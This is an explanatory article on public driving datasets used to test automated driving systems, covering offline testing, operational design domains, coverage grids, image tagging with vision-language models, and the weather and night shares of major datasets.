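# Public driving datasets for safety testing: the weather, light, traffic and roads they cover, and why many go unused

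## What public driving datasets are and how they test a driving system

A public driving dataset is a collection of traffic recordings that a company or research group offers for download. Most are recorded from a car. Yin and Berger (2017) describe the usual procedure in *When to use what data set for your self-driving car algorithm*. Engineers equip a vehicle with cameras, radar, positioning devices and a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A person then drives it on public roads while a computer logs the raw output of every sensor. Collecting data this way takes a lot of time, which other groups can save by using an existing recording to build and test driving software. Because the recording stays the same, an engineer can test two versions of a pedestrian detector in identical conditions, such as the same rain, at a desk and without putting anyone at risk.

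### The parts of an automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle. Strictly, the term covers only levels 3 to 5 of the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale, where the system performs the whole driving task, and excludes driver assistance such as lane centring or adaptive cruise control. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for all levels, because many test techniques do not depend on the level. This wider sense also suits datasets, because a recording of a dark road can test a lane-keeping assistant as well as a robotaxi.

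Tang and colleagues divide a typical ADS into four modules. Sensing collects and preprocesses data from the cameras, radar and lidar. Perception uses this data to work out where the car is, where the lanes run, what colour the traffic lights are and which objects are nearby. Planning predicts how those objects will move and chooses a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering and braking commands. A module can contain many components, meaning parts that an engineer can run and test alone, such as object detection or trajectory prediction. The survey cites a count of 28 neural networks in Apollo, the open-source ADS of the Chinese company Baidu. Some of these networks use the output of others, so an error in one can affect the next. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian, the predictor cannot predict that pedestrian's path.

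Some newer systems have an end-to-end design, in which one model turns sensor data into driving actions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOD-E2E*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, that such systems are simpler, scale better with data, and need less human labelling of intermediate things like objects and lanes. But they can be harder to test, because a purely end-to-end system may output only its chosen path, whereas a modular system also produces a list of detected pedestrians that a tester can check.

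### Kinds of dataset

A sensor dataset contains what a vehicle's cameras, lidar or radar recorded, usually with annotations, which are labels that identify what is in the recording. The vehicle's sensors determine which components the data can test and how bad conditions affect the data. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) reports that camera images degrade in low light, rain, fog and glare. Lidar gives precise distances, but its points become sparser with range, and fog also limits it. Radar works in most weather but returns only a coarse picture. Of the 265 datasets in the survey, 93 include lidar, so a tester with a lidar-based detector has far fewer to choose from than one with a camera-based detector.

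A trajectory dataset gives the paths of road users over time, without the view from a car. Researchers often extract these paths from drone or roadside video, though some come from vehicles. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, is built for predicting how road users move, and Xu and colleagues note that it supplies only numerical summaries of its camera images, not the full images. Such data can test a trajectory predictor but not whether a detector would have found a cyclist.

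Dashcam video is one of the cheaper kinds of driving data to collect. *CROWD* (2026) presents a worldwide collection of continuous urban driving filmed with dashcams. A forward-facing camera can be used in many more cities than a research car with synchronised sensors, but its video alone provides no lidar distances to check results against.

A synthetic dataset contains images or point clouds produced by a game engine, a simulator or a generative model. *FogDrive* (2026) offers driving scenes with graded fog from the open-source simulator CARLA. A simulator can vary fog in steps, which a recording crew cannot do, and it can label which pixels belong to a vehicle. The annotations can still be incomplete. An audit of *FogDrive* compared its vehicle boxes, derived from simulated lidar, with the simulator's own pixel labels. The boxes covered 99.9% of vehicles within about 20 metres and 72.0%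 of those at roughly 70 to 100 metres. A detector that correctly found one of the unlabelled distant vehicles would appear to have raised a false alarm.

### One image through an offline test

Before a driving system can be tested on a photograph of a city street, people have to mark the pedestrians in it. For KITTI, a dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*) hired annotators to place three-dimensional boxes around objects in the laser data and to note whether each object was fully visible, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. Software then projected the boxes into the photographs.

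The tester then runs the detector on the photograph. The detector returns its own boxes, each with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the tester discards those below a chosen confidence. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), a pedestrian-detection test from the car-software company CARIAD, set this limit at 0.25.

The next step is to match the detector's boxes to the annotated ones. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an annotated box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box sits 20 pixels to the right instead, the IoU falls to 0.33. Hüger requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and KITTI more than 0.5, so only the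 first box is a match under either rule.

Suppose the detector returned five boxes for the four pedestrians. Two match. Of the other three, one is the box that sits 20 pixels off, one surrounds a litter bin, and one is a second box on a pedestrian the detector had already found, which KITTI's rules treat as an error. The detector therefore has two correct detections, three false alarms and two missed pedestrians, because the pedestrian with the badly placed box still counts as missed. Precision, the share of returned boxes that are right, is 2 in 5. Recall, the share of real pedestrians found, is 2 in 4, and so is the miss rate, the share not found. The tester repeats this for every image and adds up the counts. Many benchmarks also vary the confidence limit and combine the results into one figure, average precision. Most detection papers report the mean of this figure over the object classes,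 called mAP.

This is an offline test. The images are fixed, and nothing that the detector returns for one of them alters the next.

### What a good average can hide

An average score over a dataset weights each condition by how often it appears in the data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 annotated pedestrians, 950 by day and 50 at night. A detector that finds 90% of the daytime pedestrians and 40% of the nighttime ones has an overall recall of 87.5%, even though it misses most pedestrians at night.

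*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a system that uses a camera to confirm obstacles reported by radar. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 was 0.796 over all 317 cases, about 0.87 in the two daytime groups, and 0.424 in the 92 evening cases. In the evening, the camera confirmed every real obstacle, but only about 27% of its confirmations were right, because street lamps and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. These false alarms could make a car brake for a reflection. Detectors can also miss people at night. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) shows a night scene in which the detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses pedestrians and buses around it.

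Breaking the score down by condition helps only if the data includes that condition. Hüger ran the pedestrian test on 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a European sensor dataset. A brightness measure flagged only two of them (0.2%) as night. Even a rule for selecting risky frames could pick no more than those two night frames, and Hüger left night out of the results by condition because there was too little of it. The whole dataset may not have the same shortage, but a tester who looked only at the total score would have missed it in these frames.

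### Training data and test data

Developers use the same public datasets to train components, which means adjusting a neural network until its outputs come close to the annotations. Testing a network on its training images partly measures how well it remembers them, so publishers split their data. KITTI's object benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, and Geiger and colleagues made sure that no driving sequence contributed to both. This is sensible because the cameras take ten frames a second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. nuScenes, a later dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation (checks during development) and 150 for the final test.

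Some publishers also withhold the correct answers for their test recordings. In Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, each training recording lasts 20 seconds, but each test recording stops after 12, and Waymo does not release the remaining 8. This helps keep people from tuning their systems to the benchmark. But a safety tester needs the labels to count misses at night separately, and so has to use the validation data instead.

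The split protects a test only if the component's developers kept to it, which needs checking for bought-in or pretrained models. *ReDrive* (2026), for instance, describes a driving model pretrained on front-camera video from all 700 nuScenes training scenes, along with two other public datasets. Testing that model on one of those scenes, perhaps because it showed rain, would overstate how well it handles new ones.

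Training and testing also need different data, so a dataset can be excellent for one and nearly useless for the other. Some training methods can use enormous amounts of unlabelled video, but a tester needs labels showing where the pedestrians were to count the ones the system missed.

### Offline and closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated or real car, so its output changes its next input. If it steers left, the following images come from further left. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared closed-loop testing, which they call "online", with testing on fixed image sequences. They tested three neural networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle, each both on fixed image sequences and driving a simulated car, in more than 700 scenarios that took about 350 hours to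 simulate.

Many safety violations in the closed-loop runs occurred without a large offline error, because small errors build up. A network that steers slightly too far left in every frame looks almost right offline, where the next recorded image comes from the correct position whatever the network outputs. In the simulator, the car drifts until it leaves the lane. Every large offline error, however, led to a severe violation in the closed loop. The group also looked for scenarios in which the two modes would agree, so that testers could skip some simulation, but found no conditions that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%. Offline testing was therefore enough to reject one of these steering networks, but not to accept one.

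Planning is also difficult to test offline. The test usually measures how far a planner's path strays from the human driver's, which often penalises valid alternatives, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). For example, a planner may be driving well when it waits behind a parked van that the human overtook. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results to check whether this distance predicts a planner's closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation across seven planners was -0.36, too weak in so small a sample to distinguish from no relation. An offline score that ignores the distance and instead rates things like collisions, progress and staying on the road had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Eight is still a very small sample, and one cautious planner ranked third offline but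 fifth in the closed loop, where slow driving loses points.

Some tests combine recorded data with simulation. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely and gets simulated camera views, while all other road users follow recorded paths and do not react to it. On their own, recorded data are best suited to testing components such as object or lane detection, where each image has a correct answer. For planners and end-to-end systems, they provide supporting evidence at most.

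### From KITTI to the releases of 2026

Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, date the modern period of driving datasets from KITTI's release in 2012. The KITTI team mounted four cameras and a laser scanner on the roof of an ordinary station wagon and calibrated them with checkerboards on the walls of their garage. They drove around Karlsruhe, through rural areas and on highways. Methods that ranked high on existing laboratory image collections did worse than average on the new data. However, for two of KITTI's tasks, the team removed scenes with bad lighting, such as tunnels.

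The next generation of datasets came largely from industry and was bigger and more richly annotated. nuScenes appeared in 2020 with camera, lidar and radar data, and *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) calls it one of the most influential driving datasets of recent years. The Waymo Open Dataset added 2,030 segments of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. These two and KITTI became the standard benchmarks, but Yoo and colleagues observe that together they cover only a handful of cities.

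Waymo's WOD-E2E, released in 2025, is small, with about 12 hours of driving in 4,021 segments. Waymo selected them from a huge store of driving logs for situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. NVIDIA also released a dataset in 2025, which it says contains 1,727 hours from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. As of June 2026, the NVIDIA recordings still had no public annotations, according to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026), so they were of little use for offline detector tests.

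The KITScenes Multimodal dataset from Schwarzkopf and colleagues has 11.8 hours of driving in Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen, with seven lidars and detailed maps. They recorded it from summer 2025 to spring 2026 to cover different seasons. In September 2026 Motional (2026), a developer of autonomous vehicles, released nuReasoning, which focuses on rare situations and the reasoning they require of a driving system.

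Whether a tester can find suitable data depends first on which weather, light, roads and traffic the datasets contain, in what amounts, and how this compares with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. Many datasets also go unused, and Yoo and colleagues found 647 papers that introduce real-world driving datasets, most of which later work rarely cites. The reason a dataset goes unused affects whether it can help a tester. One that others avoid because it lacks annotations will not help to count missed pedestrians, but one they have never heard of may have the rainy night streets that a test is missing.

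## Stating the conditions and measuring a dataset against them

Suppose a company is testing the pedestrian detector of a self-driving delivery van for use in and around a northern European city. The van should work by day and night, on every type of road, in rain and fog, but not in falling snow. To judge whether a public dataset suits this test, the company has to define those conditions precisely enough to measure how much of each the dataset contains. Measuring them is often harder than defining them, because publishers rarely describe the conditions in detail.

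### Writing the ODD as a list

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) offers a common structure for such a list. It applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, since a level 5 system would work everywhere and have no limits to list, but its headings suit driver assistance just as well. The standard sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed things such as the type, shape and surface of the road, its lanes and signs, and junctions. Environmental conditions include rainfall, snowfall, wind, particles in the air such as fog or dust, light, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

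A developer can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another, and the boundaries have to be objective. "Light rain" is too vague, because two engineers may disagree about whether a drizzle counts, but "up to 2.5 millimetres an hour" is objective. US weather observers separate light from moderate rain at roughly that rate, and moderate from heavy rain at about 7.6 millimetres an hour. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the standard, but there are free alternatives. BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020) is an earlier British taxonomy, and ASAM (2025), an industry standards association, has released OpenODD, a set of exchange formats for writing an ODD.

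ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle will meet where it is deployed. The van's city gets snow in January, so snow is in its target domain but not in its ODD. When snow starts, the van has to notice and safely stop driving. Under the standard, developers therefore test outside the ODD as well as inside it, and must compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see what the tests cover. Frames with snow can test whether the van's system recognises that it should not be driving, but they do not count towards the pedestrian detector's score.

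Scholtes and colleagues published an alternative scheme for urban traffic in 2021. It has six layers: the road network with its signs and signals; roadside structures such as buildings; temporary changes to either, such as roadworks; moving objects; environmental conditions; and digital information, such as a message that a traffic light sends by radio. *Towards Safer Cities*, which describes planned truck and tram recordings around the German city of Darmstadt, adds the recording vehicle and the driving scenario. The vehicle matters because a truck's camera sits higher than a car's, and a detector that works from one height may do worse from the other.

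### Completeness and representativeness

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, names nine properties that a dataset should have, including two that concern coverage, completeness and representativeness. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an incomplete dataset that has no night images although the system will drive at night. In a representative dataset, each condition should make up about the same share of the data as it does of the environment.

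A dataset can be representative without being complete, or the reverse. If the van covers 1% of its distance in fog at night, a dataset of 10,000 frames with 100 frames from those conditions is representative, but those 100 frames may contain only a few pedestrians. A dataset with equal numbers of frames in every condition would be complete but far from representative.

For a component test, completeness usually matters more, because a tester can correct the proportions afterwards by weighting the scores, but can't score a condition the dataset lacks. The detector in the earlier example finds 90% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night. If 30% of the pedestrians the van meets will be out at night, the detector's expected recall is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, or 75%, whatever the mix in the dataset.

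Abbaspour and colleagues also show how to write a data requirement that can be checked. One of their examples calls for at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A dataset with 11,000 images, 9,500 of them annotated, would not meet this requirement. A coverage requirement can take the same form, such as "at least N annotated pedestrians in rain, at night, on urban roads", where N depends on how precisely the miss rate has to be estimated.

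### From a list to a grid

The next step is to divide each kind of condition into bins and combine them. A workable set for the van is:

- weather: dry, rain, snow, fog
- light: day, dusk or dawn, night
- traffic density: sparse, moderate, dense
- road type: motorway, rural road, urban main road, residential street

Multiplying 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 gives 144 combinations, or cells, such as rain at night in dense traffic on an urban main road. Snow is outside the van's ODD, so removing its 36 cells leaves 108 for the pedestrian detector.

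Each bin needs a boundary. Light is the easiest condition to divide, because the sun's height can be calculated from the date, time and place. Day can mean that the sun is above the horizon, dusk or dawn that it is up to six degrees below, and night that it is lower still. Traffic density needs a count, such as the number of road users within 50 metres. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025), existing safety standards mostly leave these choices to expert judgement. Two testers can therefore report different coverage for the same dataset, so a coverage claim is hard to interpret unless its bins are stated.

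Some recording teams plan their drives around a grid of routes and conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small dataset that combines four routes (campus, highway, residential and rural) with six conditions (fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light). One extra well-lit campus recording brings the total to 25 scenarios. The grid lists weather and light together as conditions, so it has no separate scenario for rain in the dark, and it leaves out traffic density. A tester who needs either would have to go back to the images.

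### When there are too many cells

The number of cells in a grid is the product of the number of values for each condition. Splitting rain into light, moderate and heavy raises the total from 144 to 216, and adding whether there are roadworks doubles it to 432. The 1,000 scenes of nuScenes would average about two per cell in a grid of that size.

Software testers have a standard way to cut such a list down, called pairwise testing. Instead of every full combination, they require that every pair of values appears somewhere. The van's grid has 73 such pairs, such as rain with night, or fog with motorway. Sixteen cells are enough to contain them all, and since weather and road type alone have 16 pairs, no smaller set will do. This is one such set:

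| | Motorway | Rural road | Urban main road | Residential street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | day, sparse | dusk, moderate | night, dense | night, sparse |
| Rain | dusk, dense | day, sparse | night, sparse | night, moderate |
| Snow | night, moderate | day, dense | day, moderate | dusk, sparse |
| Fog | night, moderate | night, sparse | dusk, dense | day, dense |

Pairwise testing finds problems that two conditions cause together, but it can miss those that arise only when three or four combine. For example, the table does not include a crowded main road on a rainy night, where headlights reflect off the wet road and people block one another from view. The 16 cells are best treated as a minimum, to which the tester adds combinations that are known to be dangerous.

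Official statistics can help a tester choose what share of test frames to take from each condition. Exposure figures, from traffic counts and weather records, show how much driving happens in each condition. Crash figures, usually from police reports, show where people get hurt. If rain at night accounted for 2% of a country's driving but 6% of its serious crashes, a tester choosing 10,000 frames would take 200 from that condition by exposure and 600 by crashes. Exposure weights suit an estimate of the system's overall performance, while crash weights focus testing on the conditions where more people get hurt. But crash statistics describe human drivers. Alcohol and tiredness add to crashes at night but don't affect a detector, and fog that people handle by slowing down may still cut a lidar's range.

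*Representativeness of Driving Data*, Hiller's 2024 thesis at RWTH Aachen University, uses such weights. Hiller matched road data from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and weather data from Germany's national weather service to traffic volumes and accident records. The method identifies which combinations of conditions a set of recordings has too much or too little of, such as rain on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit, and calculates how many more kilometres to record. Someone choosing among public datasets can use the same result to see which combinations they need to find in other datasets. Representative recordings may also become easier to find, because a German research project, *Konzept zu statistisch repräsentativen Verkehrsbeobachtungen*, set out to design traffic observations representative enough for assessing automated driving.

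Published statistics often come as separate tables, one for weather and another for road type. Multiplying a share from each table gives the wrong figure for the combination when the conditions are linked. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which 60% of driving is on highways and 40% in towns, with bad weather during 25% of highway driving and 37.5% of town driving. Bad weather then makes up 30% of all driving. Multiplying 40% by 30% gives 12% for town driving in bad weather, but the true share is 40% × 37.5%, or 15%.

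The total variation distance compares a whole dataset with the real world. The tester adds up the absolute differences between the dataset's share and the real share in each cell, then halves the total. In the illustration, the real shares are 45% highway in good weather, 15% highway in bad weather, 25% town in good weather and 15% town in bad weather. A dataset with 60%, 5%, 30% and 5% in the same cells differs by 15, 10, 5 and 10 points. Half the total is 20 points, a distance of 0.20, so a fifth of the frames would have to move to other cells to match the real shares.

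The list of empty cells matters more than the distance, though, because the distance is a poor guide to what is missing. If a dataset matched the world perfectly except for one empty cell that makes up 0.2% of driving, the distance would be only 0.002, even if that cell were the most dangerous in the grid. The distance can also increase when the test improves, as when a tester deliberately collects extra night scenes.

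The reference shares also have to come from outside the dataset. In a demonstration, the Warwick group generated 1,600 scenarios with extra weight on bad weather, night and heavy traffic, yet the distance from their estimate of the real world was only about 0.002. That estimate combined a prior guess with observed counts, and the distance roughly doubled each time they doubled the small weight on the guess. This pattern would result if the observed counts came from the generated scenarios, in which case the demonstration mostly compared the scenarios with themselves. The group acknowledges that the two sides of such a comparison often share a source, and plans to address this.

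de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, also ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover the ODD, in their case to support the official approval of automated vehicles. For any such check, someone first has to know the conditions of each recording.

### Recovering the conditions of a recording

The publisher's labels are the natural place to start, because they come from people who were there or who watched the video. But *Towards Safer Cities* reports that publishers rarely annotate the exact environmental conditions and give a general indication at best. One label may also cover a whole scene, even if the car enters a tunnel or drives out of a shower partway through. The same word can mean different things in different datasets, so a tester also needs the publisher's definitions.

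*Towards Safer Cities* rates how available each of the six layers is in existing datasets and identifies outside sources that can fill gaps afterwards:

| Layer | Availability in datasets | Outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Road network, signs and signals | high | OpenStreetMap |
| Roadside structures | medium | OpenStreetMap |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | low | none |
| Moving objects | very high | none |
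| Environmental conditions | medium | Open-Meteo, a weather service |
| Digital information | low | none |

Nobody can recover digital information that the recording team did not capture. Roadworks may be visible in the images, but no public database like OpenStreetMap lists where they were on a given day, so someone has to look for them in the images.

**Light.** With a timestamp and a position, the tester can calculate the height of the sun for every frame. If the car's heading is also known, the same calculation shows when a low sun was straight ahead, although clouds may have hidden it. The main source of error is the time zone. A recording from Singapore stamped 03:00 in universal time was made at 11:00 local time, and a script that treats the timestamp as local time will label it as night.

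Open-Meteo can supply past weather for a place and time. *Towards Safer Cities* treats this as a rough estimate, because the service derives its history from meteorological models, which may not match what the vehicle experienced. It can rain in a city during a given hour without raining on a particular street at the moment of recording, and fog can be even more local. The archive is good for ruling out labels, since a snow label is almost certainly wrong after a week of dry, warm weather. It can also help identify roads that were probably still wet after the rain had stopped.

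**Road type.** *Towards Safer Cities* extracts the GPS positions from a dataset, converts them to a common format and uses them to query OpenStreetMap for nearby roads. The results include each road's type, width and any height limit. The paper uses this method to count roundabouts, which are difficult for trucks. It found four in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes, a German truck dataset, compared with 33 that trucks can use within 10 kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt.

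The Darmstadt query first returned 66 road segments because volunteers often draw one roundabout as several pieces. The team had to merge them to avoid doubling the count. Map data can also be out of date or inconsistent, and it describes the road as it is now, which may differ from the road in a ten-year-old recording. Hiller, Müller and Eckstein (2021), in *Aggregation of Road Characteristics from Online Maps and Evaluation of Datasets*, had already used online maps to evaluate datasets. Maps can be used this way only if the publisher releases positions, because otherwise the images are the only evidence.

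**Traffic density.** Neither outside source covers traffic density, but most sensor datasets annotate moving objects, so the tester can count them in each frame. If a dataset has no annotations, the tester can count objects with a detector, but one that misses people and cars in the dark will make night traffic look sparser than it was.

### Tagging images with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It can label a million frames without GPS data, a weather archive or anyone looking at them, and it needs no retraining when the list of conditions changes.

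Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four such models on 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 concepts based largely on ISO 34503. The models named the right weather concept in 32% to 77% of the weather photographs. These were fairly easy cases because the team had chosen images that showed each concept clearly, mostly by day. The test measured only recall, so it does not show how often a model reported rain or fog that was not there.

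The recall of the model GPT-4o depended heavily on the prompt. It was 40% with one flat list of all 232 labels, and 73% with separate prompts for weather, signs, markings and so on, each asking for short reasoning steps. Asking first for the road type and then for the conditions cut recall to 22%, because mistakes in the first answer caused mistakes in the second. Ünal and colleagues judge the best results too weak for a system that decides, in a moving car, whether it may drive, but good enough for offline work that a person checks.

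Yoo and colleagues ran a tougher test on real driving images from Seeing Through Fog, a northern European dataset with a weather label for each frame. They drew 100 frames for each combination of four weather labels (snow, dense fog, light fog and clear) with day or night, 800 in all. Three models received a prompt asking for the weather, time of day, road surface, visibility and their confidence. The answer "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog, so the models did not have to judge how thick it was. The best documented of the three, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, gave the right weather for these shares of frames:

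| Annotated weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The average over the eight groups is 63%, but individual results range from near-perfect to near-total failure. The other two models did no better on light fog at night, scoring 4% and 5%. Dense fog at night was also harder for them, at 51% and 46%, though all three models scored at least 95% on dense fog by day.

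The errors on clear frames have a different cause. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct labelled 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of them it also described the road as covered in snow. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model and the annotators may have meant different things by "snow". The annotators apparently counted a clear day after a snowfall as clear, whereas the model seems to have answered "snow" because there was snow on the ground.

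All three models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the four that Ünal and colleagues tested are no longer the newest. A current large model may well do better, but a tester cannot assume so for thin fog in the dark. The disagreement over the word "snow" will remain until someone defines it in the prompt.

### What tagging errors do to a coverage table

Suppose a winter dataset has 10,000 night frames, of which 9,000 are clear, 500 have light fog and 500 have falling snow. Suppose the model also makes errors at the rates Yoo and colleagues found, which include tagging 26.5% of clear frames as snow (53 of 200, day and night together). The fog row of the coverage table would then contain only 45 of the 500 real fog frames. The snow row would contain about 2,835 frames, but only 450 of them (16%) would have falling snow.

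The missing fog might lead the tester to reject a useful dataset. The false snow is worse, because the table greatly overstates the amount of snowfall data, which makes the test results misleading. If a detector finds 85% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in snowfall, its score on the "snow" frames would be about 79%, assuming equal numbers of pedestrians per frame. The tester would conclude that snow hardly affects detection. This error would mostly disappear in a dataset from a place without snow on the ground, so the rate of such errors in one dataset does not carry over to another.

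It is better to ask separately about what is falling and what is on the road. Dropping every frame that the model tags with both "snow" and "snow-covered road" would also discard real snowfall, which often covers the road. ISO 34503 separates the two as well, putting snowfall under weather and the road surface under scenery.

### Checking the tags by hand

A person should then label a random sample of frames from each tag, without seeing the model's answers. The sample is drawn from each tag because a random sample of the whole dataset would contain few frames from the rare conditions. In the winter example, only about 16 of 100 frames tagged as snow would show snowfall, so the labeler would notice the problem within an hour. If a tag is right for 90 of 100 sampled frames, it is probably right for between 83% and 94% of all frames with that tag. The frames should come from many different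 drives, and a few seconds of video help when a still image doesn't show whether snow is falling.

This finds false tags but not missed ones. The fog frames that the model missed are scattered among those with other tags, mostly in categories so large that a small sample may include only a few of them. To narrow the search, the tester can use a weather archive to select night frames from hours when the air was close to saturated, then count by hand the fog frames the model missed. The same approach works wherever two sources conflict, for example when the archive shows rain but the model tagged the frames as clear.

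For the van, the company would calculate light from time and place, take road type from OpenStreetMap and measure traffic density by counting annotated road users. For weather, it would use the publisher's frame labels where they exist and otherwise the model's tags, checked in this way. Each cell of the table should give the number of separate drives and annotated pedestrians as well as frames, because 500 frames may all come from one rainy evening. Where the sources lack the information, the cell should be marked "unknown" instead of zero. Some hand labelling may fill an unknown cell, but a zero means the company needs another dataset.

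## Weather and time of day in existing datasets

Night and rain appear in most of the large public datasets, snow in a few, and fog in very few. Sun glare and flooded roads are rarer still. The amounts vary widely, and a dataset that includes rain can have under two minutes of rainy driving or more than 15,000 rainy images. The delivery van has to find pedestrians at night, in rain and in fog, so its testers need to know how much of each condition a dataset contains.

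### Shares in the large datasets

In *DriveDiTFit*, Tu, Ji and colleagues (2024) list the share of each weather type and time of day in five well-known datasets. They were building a generator of driving images and wanted to show which conditions real recordings lack. Most of their figures match the dataset papers, but a few need correcting.

Tu and colleagues report that Waymo Open is 81.0% day, 9.9% night and 9.1% dawn or dusk, but these shares cover only the training data. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, count 646 day, 79 night and 73 dawn scenes among the 798 training scenes of the first release. Including the 202 validation scenes raises the night share to 10.2%. But a tester whose component was trained on the training scenes can use only the validation scenes, which include 23 night scenes of 20 seconds each, or less than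 eight minutes in total.

Tu and colleagues put rain at 21.9% of the nuScenes dataset. *nuScenes* (2019), by the dataset's publishers Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, reports rain in 19.4% of 40,000 annotated frames. Tu and colleagues may have counted whole scenes as rainy even when the rain stopped partway. Both papers put night at 11.6%.

*Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) reports almost 20,000 night scenes among 100,000 frames, which is consistent with the 19.0% in Tu and colleagues' list. The paper shows the weather shares only as a chart, so the figures below come from Tu and colleagues.

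BDD100K contains 100,000 American dashcam videos, with one annotated image from each. It has the best published breakdown of weather and time of day, because *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) gives image counts for combinations of the two. The training set has 69,863 images and the validation set 10,000, according to *Robust Onion* (2026). Adding up the combinations gives 7.3% rain in the training set, slightly more than the 6.9% reported in *DriveDiTFit*.

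The table also includes Cityscapes, which *CROWD* describes as daytime recordings from spring, summer and autumn without adverse weather. The two newer datasets in the table are ROVR, which is for estimating distances from camera images, and *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions and answers about driving scenes. The shares for ROVR come from *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025).

| Dataset | Rain % | Snow % | Fog % | Night % | Dawn or dusk % | Counted over |
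|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | images |
| Cityscapes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | images |
| BDD100K | 7.3 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 40.0 | 7.2 | training images |
| nuScenes | 19.4 | 0 | – | 11.6 | – | annotated frames |
| Waymo Open | 0.6 | 0 | – | 10.2 | 9.2 | training and validation scenes |
| Zenseact | 15.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 19.0 | 3.6 | frames |
| ROVR | about 4 | – | – | about 11 | – | training frames |
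| WaymoQA | 5.6 (light rain) | – | – | 18.6 | 3.9 | question-answer pairs |

A dash means that these sources give no share. The condition may be absent, or nobody may have labelled it separately.

As a rough yardstick, rain or snow falls about 11% of the time averaged over the world, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021). nuScenes and Zenseact have a higher share than that, and Waymo Open has a far lower one, at 0.6%. If the 0.6% refers to the training scenes, as Waymo's time-of-day figures do, it comes to about five scenes, or 100 seconds of rain. Waymo labels ten frames a second, so that is around 1,000 annotated frames, but most are nearly identical to their neighbours.

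BDD100K has the most night images by a wide margin, about 28,000 for training and 3,900 for validation. Zenseact has fewer, but it is the only dataset in the table with a useful amount of fog, which appears in 2.1% of its frames (about 2,100), compared with 0.1% of BDD100K's. Zenseact's frames are also less repetitive than Waymo's, because its team picked 100,000 separate moments from two years of driving in 14 European countries. The location is also an advantage for a van in northern Europe.

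About 19% of Zenseact frames were taken at night, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 190 night frames. In Hüger's pedestrian test, a brightness measure flagged only two of 1,000 Zenseact frames as night. Either Hüger's frames were far from a random sample, or the measure missed most of the night frames, perhaps because street lamps and headlights make many night images fairly bright.

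Of the two newer datasets, ROVR keeps night and rain rare by design so that researchers can study how models fail on them, but about 11% of its 193,648 training frames, or some 21,000, were still recorded at night. WaymoQA more usefully separates lit night (17.1% of its question-answer pairs) from dark night (1.5%). A dataset can therefore have plenty of night data but almost none from unlit roads, where a pedestrian is visible only in the headlights. Most other publishers don't make this distinction.

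### Tables that give only yes or no

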